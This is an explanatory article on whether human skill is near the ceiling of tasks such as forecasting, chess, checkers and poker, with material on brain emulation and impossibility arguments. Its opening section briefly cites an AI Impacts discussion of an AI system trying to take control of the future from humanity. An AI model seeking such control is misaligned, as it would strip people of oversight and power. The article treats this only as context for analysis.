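# Is human performance on some tasks near a ceiling that machines could reach but not exceed?

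## What does it mean to say that people are near the ceiling of a task?

In discussions of artificial intelligence, the ceiling of a task is the best result that any person, team or machine, including one not yet built, could achieve given the task's inputs, rules and measure of success. Headroom is the distance between the best human result and the ceiling. Chess programs have outplayed the best human players since the late 1990s, which shows that chess had a good deal of headroom. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) has none, because most children learn how to force a draw and no machine could do better against an opponent who also knows how.

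If the headroom above people on a task is small, a machine as good as the best people has little room to improve, however intelligent it is. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, describe a common assumption in arguments about advanced AI that there is "ample headroom" above people in virtually every domain, and they dispute it for some domains. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a companion page from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, considers what would happen if an AI system tried to take control of the future away from humanity. If people were already close to the ceiling on many skills, they might not be at much of a disadvantage, perhaps with help from narrower AI tools, but they would be in serious trouble if they were far below it on important skills.

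Writers disagree even about single skills. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interest. Scott Alexander leans toward the opposite view on forecasting in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

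### Tasks with a best result and tasks without one

A task is bounded if it has a best possible result. Noughts and crosses is bounded because it has finitely many positions, so the rules determine the best result each side can guarantee. Perfect play always achieves that result against any opponent, and when both sides play perfectly, the game is a draw. Chess is also bounded because its positions are finite, but there are far too many for anyone to have worked out the result of perfect play. So people can be far from the ceiling even on a bounded task.

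Proving theorems is an open-ended task with no best possible result, because harder theorems always remain. The tools can keep improving too, since Kurt Gödel showed in 1936 that some statements whose shortest proof in one system of axioms is extremely long have short proofs in a stronger system. A mathematician therefore can't be "near the ceiling" of theorem-proving as a whole, but can be near the ceiling of an exam with fifty problems worth one mark each, where nobody can score more than fifty. The ceiling depends on how the task is specified, so full marks on the exam don't show that someone has reached the limits of mathematics.

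Heninger and Johnson say headroom can be small for two reasons. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or so hard that even a superintelligence could not be very good at it, which they call a "low ceiling". Their companion page gives pinball as an example of a hard task. Heninger (2023) calculates that an atom-sized uncertainty in the ball's position grows to the size of the table's disks after 12 bounces, so neither a person nor a machine can plan a shot that far ahead.

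When people are near the ceiling of an easy task, the best of them have nearly perfect scores, so it is obvious that there is little room for improvement. On a hard task, the best people can be near the ceiling and still score poorly, so comparing their scores with perfection suggests room for improvement that does not exist. In the pinball example, the low ceiling applies to predicting the ball, but a player's score depends on more than prediction. AI Impacts points out that a machine could still beat people at pinball by reacting faster, or by hitting the ball so that it avoids the most chaotic parts of the board.

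### What can set a ceiling

The firmest ceilings are logical. In a small finite game, one can work backwards from the final positions and prove the best result each player can guarantee. In 1936, Alan Turing proved a limit of the same kind on a much larger task. He showed that for certain classes of mathematical problem, no single algorithm can correctly answer yes or no to every question, however fast the hardware.

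A second source of ceilings is limited information. If the inputs don't fully determine the outcome, even the best possible use of them leaves some error, which is called irreducible error. Someone betting on a fair coin will be right half the time in the long run, however carefully they think. These ceilings are harder to establish than logical ones, because outside games of chance, forecasters don't know the true odds.

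Physics limits how fast a signal can travel and how precisely an instrument can measure. It often limits performance by limiting what anyone can know. For example, no one can measure a pinball's position with perfect precision, and the bounces greatly magnify the small uncertainty that remains.

The last source of a ceiling is the test used to measure performance. If the answer key to a hundred-question exam is wrong on four questions, a flawless candidate scores 96, and an excellent but imperfect one might too. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) to the false summits of a mountain, because researchers solve one, discover its limitations and then build the next. A score stuck at the top of a benchmark shows the benchmark's limit and is poor evidence about the skill it was supposed to measure.

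All four apply to every agent that takes on the task as specified, whereas a human-specific limit comes from the human body or brain, and a machine need not share it. Narayanan and Kapoor name speed as the notable human-specific limit and use it to explain why machines dominate chess. They think it matters little elsewhere, since few real tasks call for rapid sequential calculation or very fast reactions. A human-specific limit can easily be mistaken for a ceiling. If the best people in a field have scored about the same for decades, they may have reached the limit of the task or only the limit of human ability, and their scores alone can't show which. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, a 2025 essay from Am I Stronger Yet?, raises this question about Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, who would lose badly to the free program Stockfish. The essay asks whether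 computers are very good at chess or people, Carlsen included, are bad at it. To answer that, one would need to know how far each of them is from perfect play, which the result of a match doesn't show.

Machines also have limits of their own that can look like ceilings, and an important one is how they learn. A program that learns by copying people seems likely to end up about as good as they are. Early versions of AlphaGo, the program that defeated a world champion at Go, began by studying human games. Google DeepMind (2017) then built AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, and described it as arguably the strongest Go player in history. It beat the champion-defeating version by 100 games to nil, so whatever had limited that version was not the ceiling of Go.

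Learning by imitation doesn't necessarily limit a model to the level of the people it copies. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on transcripts of human chess games and found that it could sometimes outperform every player in its data. Different players make different mistakes in a given position, so the good move tends to be the one they have in common, and a model that strongly favours the most probable move (known as low-temperature sampling) filters out much of the individual error. This works only if the errors are uncorrelated, because a mistake that all the players share survives the averaging. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds that a model can also outperform its sources by drawing on different specialists for different questions, or by combining pieces of knowledge that no single source had put together. The paper's framework leaves out the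 discovery of skills that none of the sources had, which is arguably the most important route to going far beyond people.

### A ceiling one can calculate

Forecasting yes-or-no events is the simplest case of a ceiling set by information. Forecasts are usually scored with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better, so the ceiling on performance is a lower limit on the score.

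Let q be the chance of the event on the available information, and p the probability that the forecaster states. With chance q the event happens and the forecaster scores (1 − p)². With chance 1 − q it does not, and the score is p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is the forecaster's error, which is zero when p equals q. The second term does not contain p, so no forecast can change it. For an event with q = 0.7, this term sets a floor of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

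| Forecast p | Forecaster's error (p − q)² | Floor q(1 − q) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 0.8 has an expected Brier score of 0.22. The best possible expected score is 0.21, so the forecaster's headroom is 0.01, the most that a machine with the same information could improve on the forecast. A know-nothing forecast of 0.5 would score 0.25, so the forecaster has already covered three quarters of the distance to the best possible score. Because 0.22 looks mediocre when compared with a perfect score of zero, a Brier score means little without some idea of the best achievable score.

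New information moves that floor. Suppose a report comes out before the event, and half the time it raises the chance from 0.7 to 0.9 and half the time it lowers it to 0.5. The old figure of 0.7 was correct on average, but a forecaster who reads the report now faces a floor of 0.09 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. The average floor falls from 0.21 to 0.17, although the forecaster is no more skilled than before. In the second case the floor rises. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classification, gives a similar example from property sales. A flat may look almost certain not to sell until one learns that it is a penthouse on Park Avenue, which makes the outcome hard to predict. On average, though, useful information lowers the floor, sometimes by a lot. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) describes an event that has a chance of 0.9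 in half of all cases and 0.1 in the rest. A forecaster who cannot tell the cases apart has to say 0.5 and expects a score of 0.25, while one who can tell them apart expects 0.09.

The forecaster who always says 0.5 in that example is perfectly calibrated, because the events happen half the time. All of the loss comes from not distinguishing between the cases. Good calibration therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster is near the ceiling set by the information that others could use.

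What counts as "irreducible" therefore depends on the information available. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a survey by Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman, gives the example of two classes of objects that overlap when one feature is measured but separate completely when a second is measured too. In *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026), Catt defines a limit on prediction only relative to a declared set of information. On this account, a disappointing forecast may come from a weak method or from inputs that contain little useful information. Catt concedes that nobody knows the true probabilities, so forecasters can seldom reach the limit and have to estimate where it lies.

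More data of the same kind may not improve that estimate. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) describes errors that no amount of data from one source can remove, but that a single observation from another source can. For example, a thousand weighings on a faulty bathroom scale won't reveal the fault, but weighing one object of known weight will. Similarly, a forecaster who has learned all they can from one source has reached the limit of that source, but may still be short of the limit of the task.

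When people and machines are compared, the ceiling depends on whether finding information is part of the task. If both work only from the same ten-page briefing, they have the same ceiling, but if they collect their own evidence, the ceiling depends on everything they could have found. A machine that reads a thousand times as much as a person can then have a lower error on the same question without having better judgement. In that case, the human limit on reading speed appears as a difference in forecasting skill.

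### Reaching the human level and passing it

The claim that machines could reach but not exceed human performance on a task combines two claims that need different evidence. We know that a machine can reach the human level if one has already done so under the same conditions and on the same measure. If none has, the case has to rest on an argument about what machines can do in general. Knowing the ceiling does not show that machines can reach the human level, because every machine could fall short of that level even if it is exactly at the ceiling.

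To show that machines cannot pass the human level, we need an estimate of the ceiling that does not come from human scores, and a measurement of how close the best people get to it. Taken literally, the claim that machines cannot do better is nearly always too strong. Alexander remarks in Astral Codex Ten that the maximum for forecasting must be at least slightly above current levels, if only because the best human forecaster sometimes has a bad day, and below perfection, because some events are unpredictable in principle. The useful debate is about the size of the gap, which also depends on which people are used for comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about trained people, particularly teams, and especially teams with simple automated tools. That is a higher bar than a lone expert, and it leaves machines less room for improvement under the same ceiling. Narayanan and Kapoor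 admit that it is unclear how much to allow for small, well-known human failings such as poor calibration.

If a machine matched human performance and then stopped improving, that would be consistent with the second claim, but other explanations would fit equally well. The machine may have learned from human examples and be repeating the mistakes they share, or the test may have no questions hard enough to show a difference.

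## Could a machine match every human skill?

There is a general argument that machines can match people even at skills no machine has yet mastered. The brain is a physical system, and a computer can reproduce the behaviour of a physical system as closely as a task requires. A machine could therefore, in principle, do anything a person can do, and do it as well.

The argument concerns performance, and Alan Turing took the same approach in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Typing hides differences of body and voice that are irrelevant to the answers.

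The philosopher David Chalmers gives a fuller version, which he calls the emulation argument, in *The Singularity* (2010). To emulate a brain is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that we will be able to emulate it before long, and that an emulation would be an artificial intelligence of at least average human level. His second step includes a prediction about what people will manage to build, which a claim about ceilings does not need. His standard of average human level is too low here, because headroom is measured from the best human result. But if a computer could reproduce an average brain, it could presumably reproduce a champion's, and a machine that stored emulations of many experts could use whichever one the task required.

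### From physics to computation

Chalmers supports the first premise from biology. Every organ appears to be a system whose parts follow laws and interact in law-governed ways, and the brain seems to be no exception. Anyone who rejects this would have to hold that something non-physical influences behaviour and that nobody could emulate or build it. Chalmers has some sympathy with the view that consciousness is non-physical, but he sees little evidence for this stronger claim. He adds that the matter is not entirely settled.

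The second premise is a form of the physical Church–Turing thesis. The original thesis, which Alonzo Church and Turing put forward separately in 1936, is that a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can compute anything a person could work out by following mechanical rules. That leaves open whether brains do anything besides follow such rules. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), the physicist David Deutsch turned the thesis into a claim about nature, that "every finitely realizable physical system can be perfectly simulated" by a universal computer that works by finite means. He counts a simulation as perfect if no experiment on the two systems' inputs and outputs could tell them apart, even statistically.

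Deutsch regards the principle as an empirical claim with the same standing as the conservation of energy. No single experiment could refute it, because one of the infinitely many possible programs might turn out to simulate the apparent counterexample. But if a physical theory contradicted the principle and survived its own tests, physicists would have to give the principle up. On Deutsch's account, even pocket calculators are possible because the laws of nature happen to allow objects that add and multiply.

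In a world of classical physics, an ordinary digital computer would fail Deutsch's strict test. Classical quantities vary continuously, so a classical system has more possible states than a computer has possible inputs, and the computer can only approximate it. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that it is compatible with the principle. Such a computer would do certain tasks faster than a Turing machine but would not compute any function of whole numbers that a Turing machine can't.

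A machine can match a person's performance without simulating that person perfectly. Brains are noisy, and nobody drives the same route exactly the same way twice. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) suggest that an emulation could be good enough if its errors were smaller than the brain's own noise. Its behaviour would then be practically indistinguishable from something the original brain might have done.

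Their report is a roadmap for building such an emulation by scanning a brain, interpreting the scan to produce a software model, and running the model. The builders would need to know what the brain's components are and how each one responds to the others, but much less about how the whole produces intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels of detail, from broad functional modules down to quantum interactions. The consensus at a 2007 workshop in Oxford was that the right level lay between networks of spiking neurons and the chemistry inside cells, a level that would require scans with a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. According to Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, a group is now preparing a much revised roadmap to cover developments since 2008.

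The physical Church–Turing thesis implies nothing about speed. Sandberg and Bostrom count an emulation as successful even if it runs slower than the original, and they warn that the thesis doesn't show that the computation is feasible. An emulated chess grandmaster who took a year over each move would lose any timed game. A skill such as surgery also requires a physical body to handle the instruments.

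An exact material copy of a brain would avoid both problems. Sandberg and Bostrom describe such a copy as a rather inflexible kind of emulating computer. It would work at the speed of a brain and could in principle control a body. If any manufactured object counts as a machine, the existence of people shows that physics allows machines with human abilities, whether or not a digital computer could simulate a brain.

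Chalmers also gives an evolutionary argument, which doesn't depend on copying anyone. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and probably much faster. But evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck, or a history too complicated to repeat. Its one success shows that human-level intelligence is possible, but is poor evidence of how easy it is to produce, because nobody would be here to ask the question if evolution had failed.

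### Gödel's theorem and a recent relative

Kurt Gödel proved that in any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, there are true statements that the system can't prove. The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) and the physicist Roger Penrose (1994) argued that people can nevertheless see that these statements are true, and that human mathematicians therefore have insights no computer could have. A core objection, which Panigrahy and Sharan (2026) trace back to Turing in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, is that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound either. A system's Gödel statement is true only if the system is consistent, so a mathematician who can't establish its consistency hasn't seen that the statement is true.

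Even if Lucas and Penrose were right about computers, their argument would not rule out every machine. As Chalmers points out, Penrose accepts that the brain is a mechanical system but thinks it relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. If so, engineers might build an artificial system that uses the same processes.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove a narrower result, that an AI system cannot be accurate, trusted and human-level at once under their strict technical definitions of these terms. A system is accurate if it never gives a false answer, although it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is accurate. It is human-level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution, so it is not human-level if there is even one such problem it can never solve.

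The proof uses a program that refers to the system judging it. Suppose that system A decides whether programs always finish running, and that A always gives some output. We can then write a program that runs A on the program's own code. If A outputs "finishes", the program loops forever, and if A outputs anything else, the program stops at once. An accurate A can never output "finishes" for this program, because doing so would make that output false. The program therefore finishes. Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can prove this by the same reasoning, but A has to abstain.

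The same trap works on people. Suppose Anna never says anything false, though she may stay silent, and someone asks her, "Will you answer no to this question?" Both "yes" and "no" would be false, so she must stay silent. A friend who trusts her can work out that the correct answer is no. The friend hasn't shown greater ability, since he would have to stay silent too if asked the same question about himself.

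The result depends heavily on the definitions. A system that made one mistake in a billion answers would not count as accurate, yet nobody holds human experts to that standard. A system that solved everything people can solve, apart from a few programs written about itself, would not count as human-level, although it might outperform everyone in practice. Trust matters too, because the human's proof depends on assuming that A is accurate. Retraining A to handle the troublesome program doesn't help, because someone can write another program about the retrained system.

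Panigrahy and Sharan extend the theorem to systems that state probabilities, but they require each stated probability to be within 0.25 of the true chance for every program on which the system doesn't abstain. Ordinary calibration is much easier, because it only requires the probabilities to be right on average. The two also show that the problem arises in finite tasks. For any time limit, there is a program that won't finish in time and a short proof of that fact, but an accurate system needs nearly all of that time to reach the same answer.

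They accept that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and don't claim that human reasoning is superior overall. The theorem gives no reason to expect machines to fall short of people at chess or translation, where a system can succeed without answering questions about its own answers.

### Understanding and rules

The ceiling of a task depends only on results, so John Searle's 1980 objection, which is about understanding, does not affect it. Searle imagined a person in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for manipulating symbols, without understanding a word of the language. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, even though the answers in his example are as good as a native speaker's. Chalmers notes that Searle, like the philosopher Ned Block, argues that an emulation might lack a mind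 even if it reproduced human behaviour. Whether a machine understands anything may still matter a great deal for other reasons.

Hubert Dreyfus (1972), by contrast, argued that computers could not match human performance because human skill does not come from applying explicit rules to symbols, as most AI programs of his time did. Chalmers replies that the brain may still be a mechanical system that works below the level of symbols, as networks of simple connected units do. Today's language models are networks of that kind, and nobody writes down the rules they follow. Dreyfus may have been right about the programs he criticised without finding a limit on machines in general.

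### Chaos and complex systems

Heninger and Johnson raise a difficulty for brain emulation in particular. A model of the brain must leave out detail below some scale, for instance by treating each neuron as a simple unit with a few variables. But neurons can behave chaotically, which means that tiny differences in their state grow exponentially. In some forms of chaos, even the statistics of the behaviour change unpredictably, so no simple model of a neuron will be good enough. The model would then have to include proteins, and perhaps atoms, which could make emulation on a classical computer enormously harder or even impossible.

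Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has what they call scale separation, which means that at some level of detail the behaviour of the larger parts isn't sensitive to what the smaller parts are doing. Computers have this property, since one can reproduce their logic operations without tracking the electric currents underneath, but turbulent fluids don't. If the brain doesn't have it either, they say, whole brain emulation is infeasible. Heninger and Johnson regard the extent and effects of chaos in the brain as at least partly unsolved.

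Chaos is a smaller problem for the claim about ceilings than for emulation. It would prevent a machine from predicting exactly what a particular person will do next month, but the machine only has to perform equally well to match that person's skill. A surgeon can tie the same knot every day even though their neurons fire a little differently each time. Heninger and Johnson think it plausible that some human abilities depend on amplified atomic-scale uncertainty, but even then, engineers could presumably build a machine with chaotic parts of its own. Heninger and Johnson also point out that emulation only sets an upper bound on how hard it is to build a machine with general human abilities, because there may be easier ways. Stockfish, for example, plays chess without a model of a grandmaster's brain.

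Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, claim more broadly that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They are materialists, so they do not dispute the first premise. They object that a computer can only run a mathematical model, and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a complex system such as a human being in a changing environment.

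Landgrebe and Smith argue that machine learning works only if future cases come from the same distribution as the training data, and that human intelligence and its environment never satisfy this condition. A central part of their argument is that these systems are non-ergodic, meaning roughly that the average over one long history can differ from the average over all possible histories. They illustrate this with a gamble in which each coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But one win and one loss leave a player with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original stake, a fall of about 5% a round, so nearly everyone who keeps playing loses almost everything.

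Landgrebe and Smith also reply to the argument from the physical Church–Turing thesis. They object that the thesis is a conjecture and not a theorem, which is consistent with Deutsch's own view of it as empirical, but they also deny that modern physics supports it. They add that simulating a brain would require its equations and the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can obtain. This objection is about what people can find out. They say explicitly that they do not claim the dynamics would be uncomputable if we knew them, so their objection does not rule out a machine that does what a brain does.

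Their last reply is that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history and could not predict an open environment. But one history is enough to match a human expert. A doctor is also one person who has learned from past cases and can't be sure that the next patient will resemble them. If the world changes too much for past experience to be a reliable guide, the ceiling is lower for people and machines alike.

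The practical part of their case is harder to dismiss, since engineers may never obtain a good enough model of a person. But the evolutionary argument suggests that they may not need one, because evolution produced the brain without a model of it. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that evolution worked on real organisms in a real environment, whereas a computer has only its model. This difference is a reason to doubt some methods of building intelligent machines, but it falls well short of proving that every method will fail.

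### Learning human skills from examples

Another objection is that matching human cognition would take too much computation. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows so quickly with its size that no realistic computer could finish. Intractable doesn't mean impossible in principle, but it would be enough to defeat any practical project.

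Van Rooij and colleagues' proof concerns an idealised engineer who can draw examples of situations and of how people behave in them. The engineer has to find a program, no longer than a given length, that chooses appropriate behaviour noticeably more often than chance. They argue that a method for doing this would solve a problem already known to be intractable. That problem is to decide, from examples of yes-or-no questions and their answers, whether some short program predicts the answers perfectly or no short program does appreciably better than guessing. Neerlandistiek (2024), an online journal of Dutch studies, describes the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models", which is an important qualification.

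Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds a gap in the proof. The proof requires a method that can learn from almost any source of examples, including sources unrelated to people. Some of these sources, such as the outputs of cryptographic functions, are hopeless for a learner. Human behaviour has much more structure. People's chess moves, for instance, reflect the rules of chess. A learner that fails on some sources may therefore still succeed on human behaviour.

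Guerzhoy shows that one could replace human behaviour in the proof with the labels of photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of images, without changing the mathematics. If the proof were sound, learning to classify those photographs would therefore be intractable, but neural networks learned to do it in 2012. Computers also couldn't learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

One might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including those whose outputs are unlearnable. Guerzhoy answers that human working memory is small, so people often do long calculations on paper, and if the examples include the written steps, the learning problem may become easier. He thinks a repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and allow for learning systems whose built-in assumptions suit the task, as those of the early image networks did. He does not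 claim to have shown that human-like behaviour is learnable, so the question remains open. Even a sound version of the theorem would apply only to machines that learn from examples of human behaviour, so it would not cover AlphaGo Zero, which learned without them.

### Tasks that require a human

The rules of some tasks exclude machines. If the law entitles a defendant to a jury of citizens, a machine can't serve as that jury, even if it weighs the evidence exactly as twelve good jurors would. Similarly, one of Sandberg and Bostrom's criteria for a successful emulation is that it can fill a particular social role, such as a job that humans normally do, and that people accept it in that role. They treat this as a partly social and economic matter, and they don't assume that an emulation with the right behaviour would automatically meet the criterion.

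A juror needs to follow testimony, notice contradictions, argue with the other jurors and apply a standard of proof. The general argument covers all of these skills. But a juror must also belong to the community in whose name the jury decides, and a machine can't gain that membership by getting better at the work. Similarly, a machine can't be a bereaved parent in a support group, however helpful its replies might be.

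Other tasks are harder to classify. Suppose patients recover equally well with a human therapist or a machine when they don't know which they have, but do worse once they learn it is a machine. The machine has matched the human skill, but it can get the human result only by deceiving patients. If the task requires honesty, the best result a machine can achieve is below the human level. Such limits come from laws and preferences, which people can change, and they don't show how well a machine could do the rest of the work.

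### How much follows from the argument

None of these objections shows that a human skill is beyond every possible machine. Where being human is not part of the task, there is good reason to think machines can in principle do at least as well as the best people. The case is strongest if "machine" means anything people could build, and somewhat weaker if it means a digital computer, because the claim then depends on an empirical principle about physics.

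The argument doesn't establish when a machine would match every human skill. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. He based those estimates on his view of the progress of AI research, and someone could accept every step of the argument and still expect the work to take a thousand years. The argument also doesn't establish what resources the work would require. Sandberg and Bostrom think simulating a brain at the quantum level may be fundamentally infeasible, and nobody has shown that a much coarser simulation would be enough.

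Even if machines could match every human skill, it wouldn't follow that they would exceed human performance. Chalmers acknowledges that, beyond a certain point, making a brain emulation more faithful doesn't make it more intelligent. A perfect copy of the world's best forecaster would forecast no better than she does. Chalmers has separate reasons for expecting machines to go beyond the human level, but how much they could gain on a particular task depends on how far human performance is from the best possible.

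## How close did human champions come to perfect play?

Games are the easiest tasks for measuring how far people are from perfect performance, because the rules are exact and researchers have calculated perfect play for a few of them. The greatest checkers player came very close to perfect play. Nobody knows how good perfect play would be in chess or Go, but it must be well above the best human play, because programs already play much better than people.

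### Games with a known ceiling

To solve a game is to work out the result of perfect play. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes three levels of solution. At the lowest level, researchers know the result of perfect play but not how to achieve it. The board game Hex, for example, is a win for the first player, but on large boards nobody knows the winning strategy. Researchers have weakly solved a game if they also know a strategy that achieves the result from the start, and strongly solved it if they know the result from every position that can arise.

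Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers, which has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. They computed the result of every position with one piece on the board, then every position with two, and so on up to ten pieces, for a total of 39 trillion positions. Other programs searched forward from the opening until they reached those positions. The forward search could skip most positions, because one good reply is enough to prove that a move doesn't win. Perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and the resulting program can't lose.

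Checkers grandmasters had suspected for decades that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The best of them, Marion Tinsley, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991, by Schaeffer and colleagues' count. In 1992 he narrowly beat their program, Chinook, in a world championship match, and he withdrew from the 1994 rematch because he was ill. Since perfect play guarantees only a draw, a player who almost never loses already gets nearly everything it guarantees. Tinsley's record may slightly overstate how well he played, though, because nearly all his opponents were human and may have failed to exploit some of his mistakes.

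Even the masters' shared knowledge contained errors. Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* describes a position that they had considered a certain win for White for 97 years, until Chinook refuted them in less than a second. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any human player. But Schaeffer told Discover that a person who played a perfect game could still draw with the finished program, so no machine could beat such a player.

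Othello has about 10²⁸ positions. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) reports a weak solution, found by searching about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions on a supercomputer. Othello is also a draw, and human experts had predicted that too. Their correct prediction doesn't show that they played nearly perfectly, because it is much easier to guess the result of perfect play than to find the right move sixty times in a row. Othello programs were stronger than people long before anyone solved the game.

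Takizawa also notes that his program never loses but may not take advantage of an opponent's blunders. A strategy that guarantees at least a draw against everyone is perfect for the purpose of solving a game, but it can still win fewer games against weak players than an ordinary strong program would.

Rubik's Cube has no opponent, so perfect play means solving it in the fewest possible moves. In 2010, Tomas Rokicki and three colleagues proved by computer that 20 moves are enough from any starting position, and most positions need only 17 or 18. In fewest-moves competitions, people have an hour to find a short solution without a computer. The best competitors average around 20 moves over three attempts, and in 2019 Sebastiano Tronto found a solution of 16. So on a typical position the best people are perhaps two or three moves from perfect. That is close for a puzzle with 43 quintillion positions,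 which suggests that the size of a game is a poor guide to how far people fall short of perfect play.

### When the ceiling depends on the opponent

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move at random with equal probability will, on average, win, lose and draw equally often whatever the opponent does, so no opponent, however intelligent, can beat that player on average. Anyone with a die can play this way, so people can reach the ceiling of perfect play in this game.

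But few people choose at random. Suppose someone plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper will win half the rounds and lose a quarter, a net gain of one win every four rounds. A player who chooses at random gains nothing from that bias toward rock. Perfect play is the safest strategy against an unknown opponent, but it isn't the one that wins the most against a flawed opponent, and the best achievable result depends on how predictable the opponent is.

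Poker has the same structure on a much larger scale. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) extends a 2015 result by the same team about a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Players can't see each other's cards, so a good player has to bluff and vary their choices at random to avoid giving their cards away. The team's program played against itself. At each decision, it kept a tally of how much better each alternative would have done, called regret, and shifted toward the alternatives with the most regret. After 1,579 rounds, which took 68.5 days on 200 computers, it had produced a strategy named Cepheus.

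Cepheus is not quite perfect. Bowling and colleagues measure the gap by its exploitability, which is how much an ideal opponent could win from it per hand, on average, beyond what the rules already give that opponent. The figure is 0.986 thousandths of a big blind, the basic unit of betting. To show how little that is, they imagine the ideal opponent playing 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. The luck in a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the luck in the lifetime average has a standard deviation of

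5 / √61,000,000 ≈ 0.00064 big blinds.

In heads-up limit Texas hold'em, an edge of one thousandth of a big blind per game is only about 1.6 times the standard error of a player's average result over a lifetime of play. A perfect opponent with that edge would still have roughly a one in twenty chance of being behind after a lifetime, so Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved.

People played much worse than Cepheus. Visitors to a website played more than three million hands against it, and 821 of them played at least 500 hands. Bowling and colleagues ranked those 821 players on half of their hands and scored them on the other half, so that a lucky streak that put someone in the top group would not also raise the group's score. The top fifth still lost 87 thousandths of a big blind per hand, more than the 50 or so that a professional typically hopes to win from a weaker player.

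These visitors were not necessarily experts, and some indirect evidence suggests that professionals were closer to the ceiling. An earlier program, Polaris, narrowly lost a match against professionals in 2007 and narrowly won one in 2008. The two versions of Polaris lose only 26 and 22 thousandths per hand to Cepheus. If professionals were about as good as Polaris, they might lose a similar amount, but that is a guess, because two evenly matched players can do very differently against a third.

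A program can lose only narrowly to a strong opponent and still have enormous weaknesses, because strong opponents don't necessarily look for them. The 2008 version of Polaris loses 22 thousandths per hand to Cepheus, but would lose 235 to an opponent who knew its weaknesses and played to exploit them. Hyperborean 2009, another early program, loses only 19 to Cepheus but would lose 441 to its worst-case opponent. Someone who saw only the results against Cepheus, which plays almost perfectly, would think Hyperborean was the better of the two and close to perfect itself.

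### Chess: what draws can show

Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that chess has between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions, roughly the square of the number in checkers. Takizawa speculates that chess might be the next great game to be solved, but thinks this might take theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers. Until then, researchers can only estimate how far chess champions are from perfect play.

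Many people suspect that chess is a draw with perfect play. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026) puts the draw rate at up to 65–75% among elite players and 95% among top chess engines. If chess is a draw, every game with a winner contains a losing mistake. In that case, top engines rarely make losing mistakes that other top engines exploit, and they may be close to the ceiling. But two engines with the same blind spot would also draw with each other, since neither could exploit it.

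In 2017, the leading chess engine, Stockfish, was already far stronger than any person, and its rivals had no systematic way to beat it, but stronger play was clearly possible. That year AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that had taught itself chess, played 100 games against Stockfish. It won 28, drew 72 and lost none, according to *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026). Stockfish's developers later adopted a neural network too, and the September 2020 release was about 130 Elo rating points stronger than the version before, which gives it an expected score of about 68% against that version.

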